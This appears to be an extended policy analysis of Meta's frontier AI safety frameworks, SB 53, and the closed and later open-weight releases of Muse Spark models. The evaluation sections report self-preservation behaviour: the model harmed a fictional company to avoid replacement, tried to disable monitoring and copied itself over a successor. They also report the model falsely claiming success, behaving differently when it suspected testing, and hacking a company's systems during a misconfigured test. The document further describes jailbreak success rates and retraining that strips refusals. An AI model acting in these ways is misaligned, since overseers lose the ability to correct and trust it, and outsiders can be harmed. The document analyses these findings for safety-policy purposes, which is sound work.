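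A law of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose Northgate's lawyers are choosing between "We will not publish the weights of any model that scores above 60 on this test" and "We will consider whether the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks" for its framework. If Northgate then publishes a model that scores 75, the attorney general might have a 90 per cent chance of proving a breach of the first sentence and a 10 per cent chance with the second. At $1 million per violation, the expected penalty is $900,000 for the exact promise and $100,000 for the vague one. Northgate could also keep the exact wording and avoid most of the risk by setting the threshold at 90.

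SB 53 does little to prevent weak frameworks, because it specifies the subjects a framework must cover but lets the company decide how strict to be. It does require companies to explain changes, which at least makes any weakening visible. The EU's AI Act works better because it requires the companies it covers to actually reduce systemic risk. A company with a weak framework can therefore still be fined, though the regulator has the harder job of showing that the risk was too high.

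Companies already had an incentive to write vaguely before 2026, because they didn't want to be caught breaking a promise. SB 53 adds a legal risk. In April 2026, Meta rewrote its framework for the first time since the law took effect.

### Opposition to state AI laws

The California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wanted amendments. The analysis does not list Meta on either side, but Meta belongs to both groups that wanted amendments. Because a company can let a trade association argue for it, Meta's absence from the list is little evidence of its position.

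Meta has also tried to influence who writes such laws. In August and September 2025, as SB 53 neared the end of the legislative process, it announced two political committees, one for California and one for other states, to support candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. It planned to spend tens of millions of dollars. The committees are consistent with Meta's safety pledges, since a company may think that voluntary rules work better than laws, but they make it less likely that Meta sees voluntary frameworks as a first step towards binding ones.

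The federal government has threatened the state laws more directly. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If a court or Congress set aside SB 53 and the RAISE Act without a replacement, Meta's framework would become voluntary again in the United States.

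## Muse Spark, kept closed in April 2026

Every generation of Llama had come with weights that people could download. On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI lab, and kept the weights private. The same day it published the April 2026 Framework, the rewritten rules it had used to assess the model. Before adding safeguards, Meta had rated Muse Spark high-risk for chemical and biological weapons. If that rating is why Meta kept the weights private, this would be the first known case of the company giving up an open release to keep a safety promise.

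### The reasons Meta gave

Meta did not explain at launch why it kept Muse Spark closed. In its newsroom post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), it wrote that the model was "purpose-built for Meta's products" and that it hoped to open-source future versions. The longer technical post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), does not mention the weights. Zuckerberg added on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

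Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave the safety explanation in an interview with Bloomberg. *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*, a summary on Particle.news, reports that Wang said Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary after finding elevated risks, including biological ones, early in training, and that the earlier open-source approach no longer suited its most advanced models. This fits the high rating that Meta published. But the summary is second-hand, and it does not specify which test revealed the risks or whether Meta had planned an open release until then.

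Meta's product plans provide a commercial reason for keeping Muse Spark closed, although nobody at Meta presented them as one. Meta planned to use the model to run its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses. By May the assistant could also help shoppers search Facebook Marketplace. Publishing the weights would have done little harm to this business, because a downloaded copy comes without Instagram posts or Marketplace listings. It would have hurt sales of the model itself much more, and Meta was already offering selected partners access through an API.

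Competition is the most speculative reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. Meta claimed that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Competitors could have learned something about the model's design from its weights, though not the full training method. Wang acknowledged that Muse Spark trailed its rivals in coding, and *Life After Llama* also found it weak in agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps by itself. Makers of weaker open-weight models would therefore have gained more from the weights than the companies ahead of Meta.

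Zuckerberg was asked about openness again that summer. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'* quotes him: "It's not that everything we do is open source either." He repeated his objection to labs that keep their most advanced models to themselves, but that objection did not apply to Muse Spark.

### Risk before and after safeguards

Under the April 2026 Framework, Meta rates a model without its safeguards and then assesses the residual risk with them in place. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives both assessments for Muse Spark. The report is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch, but the technical post and the announcement of the new rules had already referred readers to it, so Meta may have revised an earlier version.

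| Domain | Rating before safeguards | Rating at release | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High | Moderate or lower | Useful answers on 30 of 44 tasks that normally hold attackers back |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Completed none of ten simulated attacks on networks |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Well short of the skills needed to automate AI research |

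Meta reached the high rating by first testing general scientific skill. Muse Spark scored 49.7 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory problems. This was well above human virologists' score and nearly double the 26.1 per cent scored by Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta had published a year earlier.

Knowing virology is not enough to make a weapon, so Meta also worked with the British AI company Faculty on 44 tasks difficult enough to stop many attackers. The tasks covered making or purifying a chemical agent, acquiring and producing a biological one, planning an attack, and avoiding detection. Specialists wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70 per cent.

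Muse Spark reached the lower mark or better on ten of 15 chemical tasks, eight of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational ones. Meta tested a "helpful-only" version, which had not been trained to refuse requests. The model had no internet access or other tools, so Meta treated the results as a lower bound. Meta also admitted that its experts disagreed about how to design the tasks and how good an answer had to be to help anyone in practice.

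Meta rated the model high risk because it could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack. This was a stricter standard than the one Meta's researchers used in the 2024 Llama 3.1 studies. They looked for a significant benefit to attackers, did not find one, and judged the risk low.

Meta set the cybersecurity rating in two stages. If a model has at least a 75 per cent chance of solving simple hacking challenges in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it high and moves on to harder tests. Muse Spark averaged 79 per cent on Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, so it had to take the harder tests. The security company Irregular gave it ten simulated attacks that required moving between several computers. Muse Spark completed none of them in 20 attempts at each. It could often scout a network and sometimes break into the first machine,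 but it failed to get from there to the next.

Irregular also found that Muse Spark could solve 19 of 27 tasks that each covered a single step of an attack. Meta acknowledged that reliable help with single steps could matter to attackers who can manage the rest themselves. Still, the model trailed its competitors, solving 65.4 per cent of the Cybench challenges at the first attempt, against 93 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

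To assess loss-of-control risk, Meta asked whether Muse Spark could defeat the company's two main ways of tracking it, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. One danger is that AI speeds up AI research so much that testers cannot keep up. The model won a medal in 15.8 per cent of a set of machine-learning competitions, far below the 60 per cent that Meta considers a sign of enough skill to pose this danger.

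Muse Spark came much closer to the limit on behaviour. In the Agentic Misalignment test, a model acts as an agent in an invented company and has an incentive to do harm, for example to avoid being replaced. Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7 per cent of cases, just under the 50 per cent that Meta's framework gives as an example limit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. The framework's example for honesty is also generous, since a model need only score 40 per cent on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Muse Spark scored 89.1 per cent. Meta finished the framework the day before the launch, when it presumably had these results, so the passing marks are weak evidence that the model is safe.

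### What outsiders tested

Some of the outsiders who took part in the assessment were more independent than others. Consultants helped design the tests for chemical and biological risks and reviewed some of the answers. Irregular ran its own private challenges with its own methods. Meta's scientists also ran tests themselves using PropensityBench, a framework led by the University of Maryland, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*.

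The most critical findings came from Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive people. Muse Spark misrepresented or concealed something in an average of 8 per cent of Apollo's test cases, and on impossible coding tasks it falsely claimed success up to 30 per cent of the time. When Apollo gave the model a strong reason to protect its assigned goal, it tried to disable monitoring "at significant rates" and often copied itself to another server to replace its successor. These situations were artificial, and some explicitly encouraged the model, so the results show what it may do under pressure, not how often it would misbehave in an ordinary chat.

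Apollo also found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model it had examined. The model called some scenarios "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it. Apollo could not tell whether this had changed the results. If it had, the 8 per cent figure might be too low.

Meta investigated and found signs of an effect on behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, and none of the three tested dangerous abilities. Muse Spark voiced suspicion in nearly a fifth of its answers on public tests but in 2 per cent or fewer on Meta's private ones, possibly because its training data included discussions of the public tests. Meta decided this was not a reason to delay the release. The finding matters less for the chemical and biological rating, because the model voiced suspicion in at most 2.1 per cent of answers to any set of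 questions there, and hiding its skills would only have made it look safer than it was.

The assessment did not fully cover novel biological weapons made by groups with extensive resources, which the 2025 and 2026 frameworks both list among the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent. Meta wrote that Muse Spark "may show similar risks" in this area, but put off a full assessment until a future deployment called for one, reasoning that the model was available only in Meta's own product, without an API. Yet Meta had offered an API to selected partners in the launch posts, and an API makes it easier to connect a model to the design tools that such groups would use.

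### How the framework changed

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous". Most of the changes fit that description, but the rule for the most dangerous models became looser.

| Subject | Version 1.1, February 2025 | April 2026 Framework | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models (the introduction also included those that match them) | Those likely to exceed Meta's own earlier models in a dangerous domain, or trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Stronger |
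| High risk | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario, without enabling it | Could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario | Stronger |
| Critical risk | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | The same, or further development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario | Stronger |
| Response to high risk | No release until the risk is moderate | Deployment once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | About the same |
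| Response to critical risk | Stop development until Meta finds adequate safeguards; no release | Develop only if risks are "within acceptable levels"; deploy once safeguards reduce them to moderate or lower | Weaker |
| Domains | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control | Stronger |
| Protected network in the main hacking scenario | State-of-the-art protection | Security typical of that kind of organisation | Stronger |
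| Public reporting | No promise to publish a model's rating | A preparedness report for every open or closed frontier release | Stronger |
| Approval | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Stronger, but still internal |

The most important change is the phrase "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being "a material factor in a given outcome". A model can meet this standard even if another model could do the same job, so it is no longer exempt just because an equally dangerous model exists. The new wording also closes a gap between the old levels, since a model that enabled an attack but wasn't the only one to do so counted as neither high nor critical.

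In Meta's comparison, Muse Spark gave useful answers on 30 of the 44 weapons tasks, and the best open-weight model, which Meta did not name, did so on 29. The open-weight model also marked all the answers, which may have favoured it. Under the 2025 Framework, Meta could have compared Muse Spark with existing models, found almost no uplift, and rated it moderate, which would have left the company free to publish the weights. Under the new standard, the existence of a similar model does not lower the rating.

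Meta closed a second loophole in its criteria for including a danger. An outcome now counts as "net new" if people could not bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Meta therefore can no longer use a competitor's dangerous release as a reason to stop testing for the same danger. But its definition of an uplift study still includes existing AI models in the baseline, so the evidence could still compare Meta's model with those already available.

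The rule for critical risk moved the other way, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Under the table of risk levels, Meta may continue development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but it does not define "acceptable" there. The stricter text below the table allows development to continue only if validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta follows the text, the change is small, since the old rule also let work resume once there were adequate safeguards. If it follows the table, its leaders can decide what level of risk is acceptable.

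Meta still promises to protect critical models from theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

The 2025 Framework covered only harm by people who misused a model, so loss of control is a new domain. It includes AI that evades monitoring, behaves differently in tests, or improves so fast that testers fall behind. Meta also listed nuclear and radiological weapons and AI-controlled machines as emerging risks but set no thresholds for them.

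Naming the people who approve a release makes it clear who is to blame for a bad decision. For Muse Spark, the Chief AI Officer, Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk both took part in the decision. But Wang also leads the lab that builds the models, and he supervises the Director. Another improvement is that staff can report breaches of the framework anonymously and with protection against retaliation. Their reports go to an internal governance team and to the same two officers who approve releases.

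The preparedness report is the change that outsiders can check most easily. It must give the model's rating, the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for release, although Meta may redact trade secrets. Meta published no rating for Llama 4, but it published more than 150 pages on Muse Spark, including unflattering results. It then issued the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, on the next version. So Meta kept its promise at least at first, though California's SB 53 may have been the reason.

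### Special rules for open weights

Unlike the 2025 Framework, the April 2026 Framework specifies whether Meta will test what an attacker could do by retraining a downloaded model. For closed models, testers assume an attacker can only send requests, perhaps worded to get around the safeguards. For open-weight releases, they must also consider attackers who "modify model behavior through continued training".

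If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, its testers must give the model some extra training in the dangerous subject to estimate the upper bound of its abilities. Meta applies the same rule to an API that lets customers train the model further, since they could also train it in that subject.

A company deciding whether a model is safe to publish needs to test it with its refusals removed, to measure what it can already do, and again after further training, to measure what others could train it to do. In an invented example, a model gives useful answers to 5 per cent of questions about a dangerous procedure because it refuses most of them. The figure rises to 45 per cent when testers remove the refusals, and to 60 per cent when they then train the model on specialist literature. If the threshold is 50 per cent, a company that only removed the refusals would rate the model safe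 to publish.

The rule is a clear improvement, but the test result is only an estimate. Meta has to choose how much data and computing power to use, and an attacker may later have better methods than its testers had. Meta promises only to "attempt" to find the upper bound. An open-weight developer therefore needs a margin between the tested score and the threshold, and the framework does not specify one.

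If Meta releases a closed model and later wants to publish its weights, it must update the preparedness report. This stops it from relying on the closed model's rating, which may have depended on safeguards that an open release would lose.

### The 80 and 40 per cent criterion

The April 2026 Framework gives an example of what Meta expects from its safeguards against biological misuse. The example uses BioTIER, a set of 501 requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. A model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time under a typical set of attacks designed to get around its refusals. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them for riskier releases.

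These bars are low enough that a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to 100 of the 501 requests, or to 300 under attack. If each attack had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, someone who tried three different attacks on the same request would get an unsafe answer about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4³). The real figure would be lower, because a model that resists one attack on a request will often resist another.

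Muse Spark did much better than the criterion requires. In the Meta AI app it refused 98 per cent of the BioTIER requests, more than any model Meta compared it with. It refused at least 92.6 per cent under each of five kinds of attack. But those attacks used fixed templates, and a persistent person can adapt. In a separate test of 202 kinds of harmful request, an automated attacker that could adjust its approach over several messages succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta planned to add adaptive attacks to its chemical and biological tests.

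Refusals do not have to stop every harmful request in the Meta AI app, because Meta also monitors how people use it. Someone might get an answer by making the same request three times, but the attempts would leave a record.

Refusals protect much less once people have the weights, partly because some refusals come from filters on Meta's servers. In Meta's results, for example, Muse Spark alone complied 68.8 per cent of the time when asked to play a scammer trying to win a victim's trust, compared with at most 0.4 per cent with the filters in Meta AI.

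Other refusals come from the model's training. For some subjects, training alone was enough. Even without the filters, Muse Spark complied with only 0.2 per cent of requests for help with severe cyberattacks. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove these refusals. Meta's testers didn't need to retrain the open-weight models in their comparison. They reduced refusals to a manageable level by writing a new safety policy into the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

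A downloaded model could therefore meet the 80 and 40 per cent criterion on the day of release and refuse almost nothing a week later. Taken literally, Meta's rule about attackers who retrain a model would require the company to measure refusals after such retraining, and few models would pass. The framework does not state whether this rule applies to the biological criterion. Filtering the training data is a better safeguard for an open model. Meta filtered Muse Spark's data, but the helpful-only version still did well enough on the weapons tasks to be rated high.

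### Were the weights withheld under a threshold?

Under the rules Meta published that day, it could not properly have released Muse Spark's weights. The model was high-risk, so Meta had to show that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate in the form it planned to release. The safeguards it described were mostly refusals and user monitoring, which lowered the rating for a closed product but would largely fail in an open release. The Seoul commitments can lead to the same result.

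That does not establish that the threshold was the reason Meta kept the model closed. Meta's testers did not run the retraining tests that an open release requires. Meta explained that it had assumed "a user without access to model weights", so the testing started from the premise that the model would be closed. If Meta had wanted to publish the weights and the results had stopped it, it would more likely have run those tests and reported the failure.

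Wang's account can be reconciled with this. Early training may have caused concern, leading Meta's leaders to choose a closed release, which the testers then assumed in their work. If so, the risk did change the decision, but through a judgement made before the formal assessment and before the new framework was final. Meta has not published anything to confirm this order of events, such as an abandoned plan for an open release.

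The older pledges probably did not force Meta to keep Muse Spark closed either, since Meta could easily have argued for a moderate rating under the 2025 Framework.

Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the model closed, since it was preparing to sell access and had spent heavily to rebuild its AI lab. By the test applied to Northgate, a pledge binds only if the company would otherwise have published the weights. Meta might have done so, given its history and its stated hope of opening later versions, but its product plans suggest that it would have waited in any case. Muse Spark is therefore good evidence that Meta assessed a dangerous ability and released the model in a form consistent with its rules, but only modest evidence that the rules changed its decision. A harder test came in August 2026, when Meta promised to open the weights of a later Muse Spark model, which it released that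 October.

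## Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026

Meta published the weights of a Muse Spark model on 15 October 2026, two months after promising to. This was a harder test of its safety framework than the closed launch in April. Meta had rated the first Muse Spark high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before adding safeguards, and many of those safeguards worked only while Meta ran the model on its own servers. To release the weights of a later version and keep to that framework, Meta had to establish that the risk was moderate even when people could alter the model.

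### Muse Glimmer and the August promise

Meta began with a small model, Muse Glimmer, which it released on 10 August, the day it published Zuckerberg's essay on superintelligence. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Llama 4 Scout. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), a model of that size would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta's engineers compressed it to under 20, so it can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta trained it on data that the closed Muse Spark models had generated, which made some of their skill available to anyone, as had happened when Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick from Behemoth.

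Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers the same three risks as the April 2026 Framework and rates the chemical and biological risk moderate or lower. This was an improvement on Llama 4, for which Meta had given no risk level. But a model that fits on a personal computer was unlikely to be rated high, and Meta lost nothing by reporting a good result.

Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes Zuckerberg as writing in his essay that Meta would resume releasing some open models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, Meta also said it would open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". It did so a little over nine weeks later.

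Muse Spark 1.2 was a coding-focused update that Meta had launched five days earlier, on 5 August. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) listed its price as $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Customers who let Meta use their data to improve its products paid $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output.

Meta was therefore promising to give away a model it had just started to sell, which is some evidence against the view that it releases openly only the models it cannot charge for. However, Meta would accept less than a tenth of the price in exchange for data, and this discount suggests that the fees mattered less than they appear to.

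### The hacking incident

Also on 5 August, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that a Muse Spark model had hacked into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. In an explanation reported by CNN and quoted by Willison, the spokesperson said that Irregular, the security company that tests Meta's models, had set up the test wrongly and "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". The model then exploited a flaw in the other company's security. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents.

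Irregular's earlier results had supported the first Muse Spark's cybersecurity rating of moderate or lower. In *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular reported that the model could not complete a full attack from start to finish, although it solved four of six hard or expert-level single-step challenges at least once. The August break-in does not contradict this, because one badly protected company is an easier target than a network designed to test experts, and Meta's statement did not specify which version of Muse Spark was involved. But the break-in is a reminder that a model can do real damage without being able to complete the long attacks in Irregular's tests.

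Meta announced its plan for the open release five days after the incident and carried it out. The incident may have influenced the extra safety training or the timing, but Meta's October announcement does not mention it.

It does show the control Meta would give up. A tester can disconnect a model that reaches the internet by mistake, but Meta cannot disconnect a downloaded copy.

### Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder

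Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. Constantin reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3. Wang considered 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any Chinese model then available.

On 12 October, Meta introduced a stronger series, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, built on larger base models than Muse Spark's (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). A base model is the model a developer has after the main training run, before further training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Meta offered Muse Wonder through its API and its coding tool, Muse Code.

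Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, citing security and performance, according to Kitson. By the time Meta opened 1.2, customers who wanted its best models could choose between two newer, closed ones. Meta therefore gave up less by opening 1.2 in October than it would have in August. A company that cared only about revenue might also have waited, so the delay is little evidence of caution about safety.

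The open and closed models are closer than their version numbers suggest. According to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's PyTorch team, Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3. The lead Wang claimed for 1.3 must therefore come mostly from later training, which others can also attempt on the weights Meta published.

### What Meta released and on what terms

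Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It can take in a million tokens at once, enough for a large collection of code. On the day of release, seven companies offered it through their own APIs, and people could download the weights from four sites, including Hugging Face.

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model so far, and Meta's own test results support this. On JobBench, a test of AI agents, the model scored 61.8, compared with 31.1 for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (Riley, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, 2026).

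Muse Glimmer's licence lets people do almost anything with the model, but Muse Spark Open came under a new Muse Model License with several conditions:

- Developers may adapt the model and build it into their own software without paying.
- A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months.
- Products built on the model must display the words "Built with Muse Spark Open".
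- Nobody may use it for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

Under the Llama licences, companies with more than 700 million users had to seek permission. The new revenue rule applies to far smaller companies, but only if they sell access to the model. For example, a supermarket chain with $5 billion in revenue could run Muse Spark Open for its own staff without paying, but a cloud company with $25 million would need an agreement to rent it out. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that the Llama rule had a similar purpose, which was to get Meta a share when cloud companies resold its work. Meta now also sells access itself, so the clause protects it from competitors who would sell Meta's model more cheaply.

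Like the Llama licences, the new licence restricts what people may use the model for, so it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source and probably does not qualify for the EU's open-source exemption.

The licence's ban on certain uses does little for safety. It gives Meta grounds to sue a defence contractor that ignores it, but someone planning an attack would also be willing to violate a licence.

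### Meta's safety case

Meta made its safety case in three short paragraphs of the release announcement. It wrote that open weights "carry their own considerations", so it had given the model additional safety training. It said it had also evaluated the model under its framework, "covering the most severe risks", and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

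The PyTorch team said more specifically that the extra training was meant to make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". This addresses a weakness, because the first Muse Spark relied partly on filters on Meta's servers, which do not come with a downloaded copy. The extra training protects people who use the model as Meta supplied it and makes casual misuse harder.

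It does not solve the problem of people who retrain the model. The PyTorch team announced that TorchTitan, its free training software, supported Muse Spark Open from the first day, so developers could train it on their own examples or reward it for completing tasks. The ability to retrain a model is a large part of why people want open weights. But the same software that a company can use to teach the model its accounting rules can also be used to teach it to stop refusing requests.

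How much this matters depends on how the model is released. Suppose 1,000 people want dangerous help from a model, and each has a 2 per cent chance of getting around its safeguards. If Meta runs the model, about 20 succeed, and Meta can close their accounts when it notices. If they can download it, at least one will almost certainly remove the safeguards, since the chance that nobody does is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. That person can post the altered copy, which the others can use without any special skill.

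The invented example overstates the danger somewhat, because the 999 still have to find the copy and a machine that can run it, and hosting sites can delete it. But adapted copies of open models are common. Unsloth, a company that prepares models for smaller computers, has posted a compressed version of Muse Spark Open, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, as the licence permits.

### How could it have met the thresholds?

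Under the April 2026 Framework, Meta may deploy a model only if the risk with safeguards in place is moderate or lower. The ratings of related models make this requirement hard to meet for an open release. The first Muse Spark was high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta could not rule out Muse Wonder reaching the same high threshold without safeguards, but judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them.

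Muse Spark 1.2 falls between these two models in age and ability, so it would be surprising if it alone had been moderate before safeguards. A closed version could have relied on the same filters, account checks and monitoring as the others, but a moderate rating for an open model requires a different explanation. There are four plausible ones.

Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge from the model, or found that it had less than related models. This would be the most reassuring explanation, because an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge. But Meta also filtered the first Muse Spark's training data, and that model was still rated high.

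The extra safety training may have survived Meta's attempts to undo it. That would be a notable technical achievement, because further training can usually remove a model's refusals. It would also matter to every company that publishes weights.

Meta may also have decided that the model added little to what people could already download. The April text discourages this reasoning, since a model can be high-risk even if a similar one exists. But Meta's definition of an uplift study still allows comparison with existing AI.

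Or Meta may have changed the thresholds. The framework it cited in October had a new name.

The announcement does not specify which of these reasons applied. "It met the thresholds" would be true in all four cases, though the danger to the public would be very different. To tell them apart, a reader needs the ratings before and after safeguards, and a description of what the testers assumed an attacker could do.

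In April Meta wrote that the same standards would apply to open and closed models, but an open release needs the safety evidence sooner. If a reader finds a serious mistake in a late report, Meta can still withdraw a closed model, whereas with an open one it can only improve the next. Meta dated its main report on the first Muse Spark 20 days after the launch, and it also promised the full report on Muse Wonder "soon".

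Meta's statement now carries some legal weight. Under California's SB 53, the company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a false or misleading claim about complying with its own framework. It faced no such penalty when it made a similar claim about Llama 4.

### Testing what a retrained model could do

Meta wrote in October that it had evaluated Muse Spark Open "in line with" its framework. If the April rule on open releases still applied, that implies testers had retrained the model in dangerous subjects to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The announcement does not mention retraining, and its claim of "strong safeguards" is about how the model behaves as released.

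OpenAI had already run a test like this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then trained it further in biology and hacking, with access to tools. The resulting model still fell short of the "high" level in OpenAI's own framework and did less well than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open models. OpenAI published the method and results, and said they had contributed to its decision to release the model.

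OpenAI's study was not conclusive. Attackers may find better training methods in later years, when OpenAI can no longer withdraw the model. OpenAI was also assessing its own product. But the study tested the right thing, and readers could see how far below the threshold the retrained model was.

Meta faced a harder version of the same test with Muse Spark Open. In April, Meta rated the first Muse Spark high on its scale even without any training in dangerous subjects, and retraining tends to increase a model's abilities. A retrained Muse Spark Open should therefore have done at least as well on the weapons tasks as the first model, unless Meta had first removed some of the dangerous knowledge.

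Muse Spark 1.3 shares a base model with Muse Spark Open, so its results also show roughly what a company with Meta's skill and budget can get from that base with more training, at least in the subjects Meta chose to teach it. An attacker would have much less money but would want only one narrow skill. If Meta's tests of 1.3 found a dangerous ability that 1.2 lacked, Meta should have counted that as evidence about what people could eventually train the open model to do.

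### The framework's new name

When Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, it called its rules the Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Its 9 July report on Muse Spark 1.1 still used the name from April, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta therefore changed the name between those dates, a period that includes Zuckerberg's essay and his promise to resume open releases.

The framework's basic structure seems to have survived. In October, Meta assessed Muse Wonder for the same three risks it had listed in April (cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control) and still used the high and moderate levels. The announcement of Muse Spark Open links to a single post, on developing capable models responsibly, for both the framework and the special considerations of open weights. This suggests that Meta considered open releases when it presented the new version, and perhaps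 revised the rules for them.

The two April rules that matter most for comparing the versions are the "substantially contribute" standard for high risk and the requirement to retrain a model before publishing it. If Meta kept both, the October release met a demanding standard. If Meta weakened either one shortly before a release that the old rule might have blocked, it would have changed the framework to suit its plans. SB 53 requires Meta to explain any material change, so a weakening should at least leave a record.

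### The role of Meta's directors

Zuckerberg also promised in August that people outside management would have a say in model releases. According to Axios, Meta's "independent board" would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether models met them. Zuckerberg gave this role to the independent directors on Meta's existing board rather than to a new body.

Under the April arrangement, Wang or an officer he supervises could approve a release. The proposal improves on this because independent directors do not work for Wang and he cannot dismiss them.

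Meta's directors are less independent of Zuckerberg, who has long controlled a majority of the shareholder votes that elect them. They are also part-time, and would depend on Meta's staff to provide test results and explain them. Directors can do this sort of work well, as they do when they oversee a company's accounts, but there they have outside auditors and detailed accounting rules.

It is unclear whether the power to review a release includes the power to stop it. An open-weight model also has to be reviewed before publication, or the review can only affect later models.

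Muse Spark Open was the obvious first use of the new procedure, because Zuckerberg had promised the open release alongside it. Meta's announcement does not mention the directors. They may have approved the thresholds that the model met, and the framework's new name may date from that approval, but this is a guess. If they cleared the release, Meta had good reason to say so, since it would have answered critics who complain that the company assesses its own work.

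### Do Chinese open models make the release safe?

The best argument for publishing Muse Spark Open, whether or not its safeguards work, is that Chinese companies publish the weights of models that are about as good, so a criminal who could not get Meta's model could use one of theirs. If so, withholding it would have prevented very little harm and deprived many honest users of a useful model.

Chinese open models beat Muse Spark Open on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, as Riley noted. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85, and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 also scored above Muse Spark Open's 76.4. In April, the best open-weight model in Meta's weapons comparison gave useful answers on 29 of 44 tasks, one fewer than the first Muse Spark.

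Wang also cites competition. He expects open models to dominate the industry and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States, Kitson reports. This is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the model is.

The comparison with Chinese models is weaker than it looks, because most of it concerns ordinary work. Muse Spark Open beat every competitor in Meta's table, including the Chinese ones, on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can work out which of 220 software tools to use for a task. An attacker might care more about that skill than about coding. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, considered in its report on open weights whether they might help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether they might make cyberattacks easier. Scores on general coding tests provide limited evidence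 about the cyberattack risk and almost none about the weapons risk.

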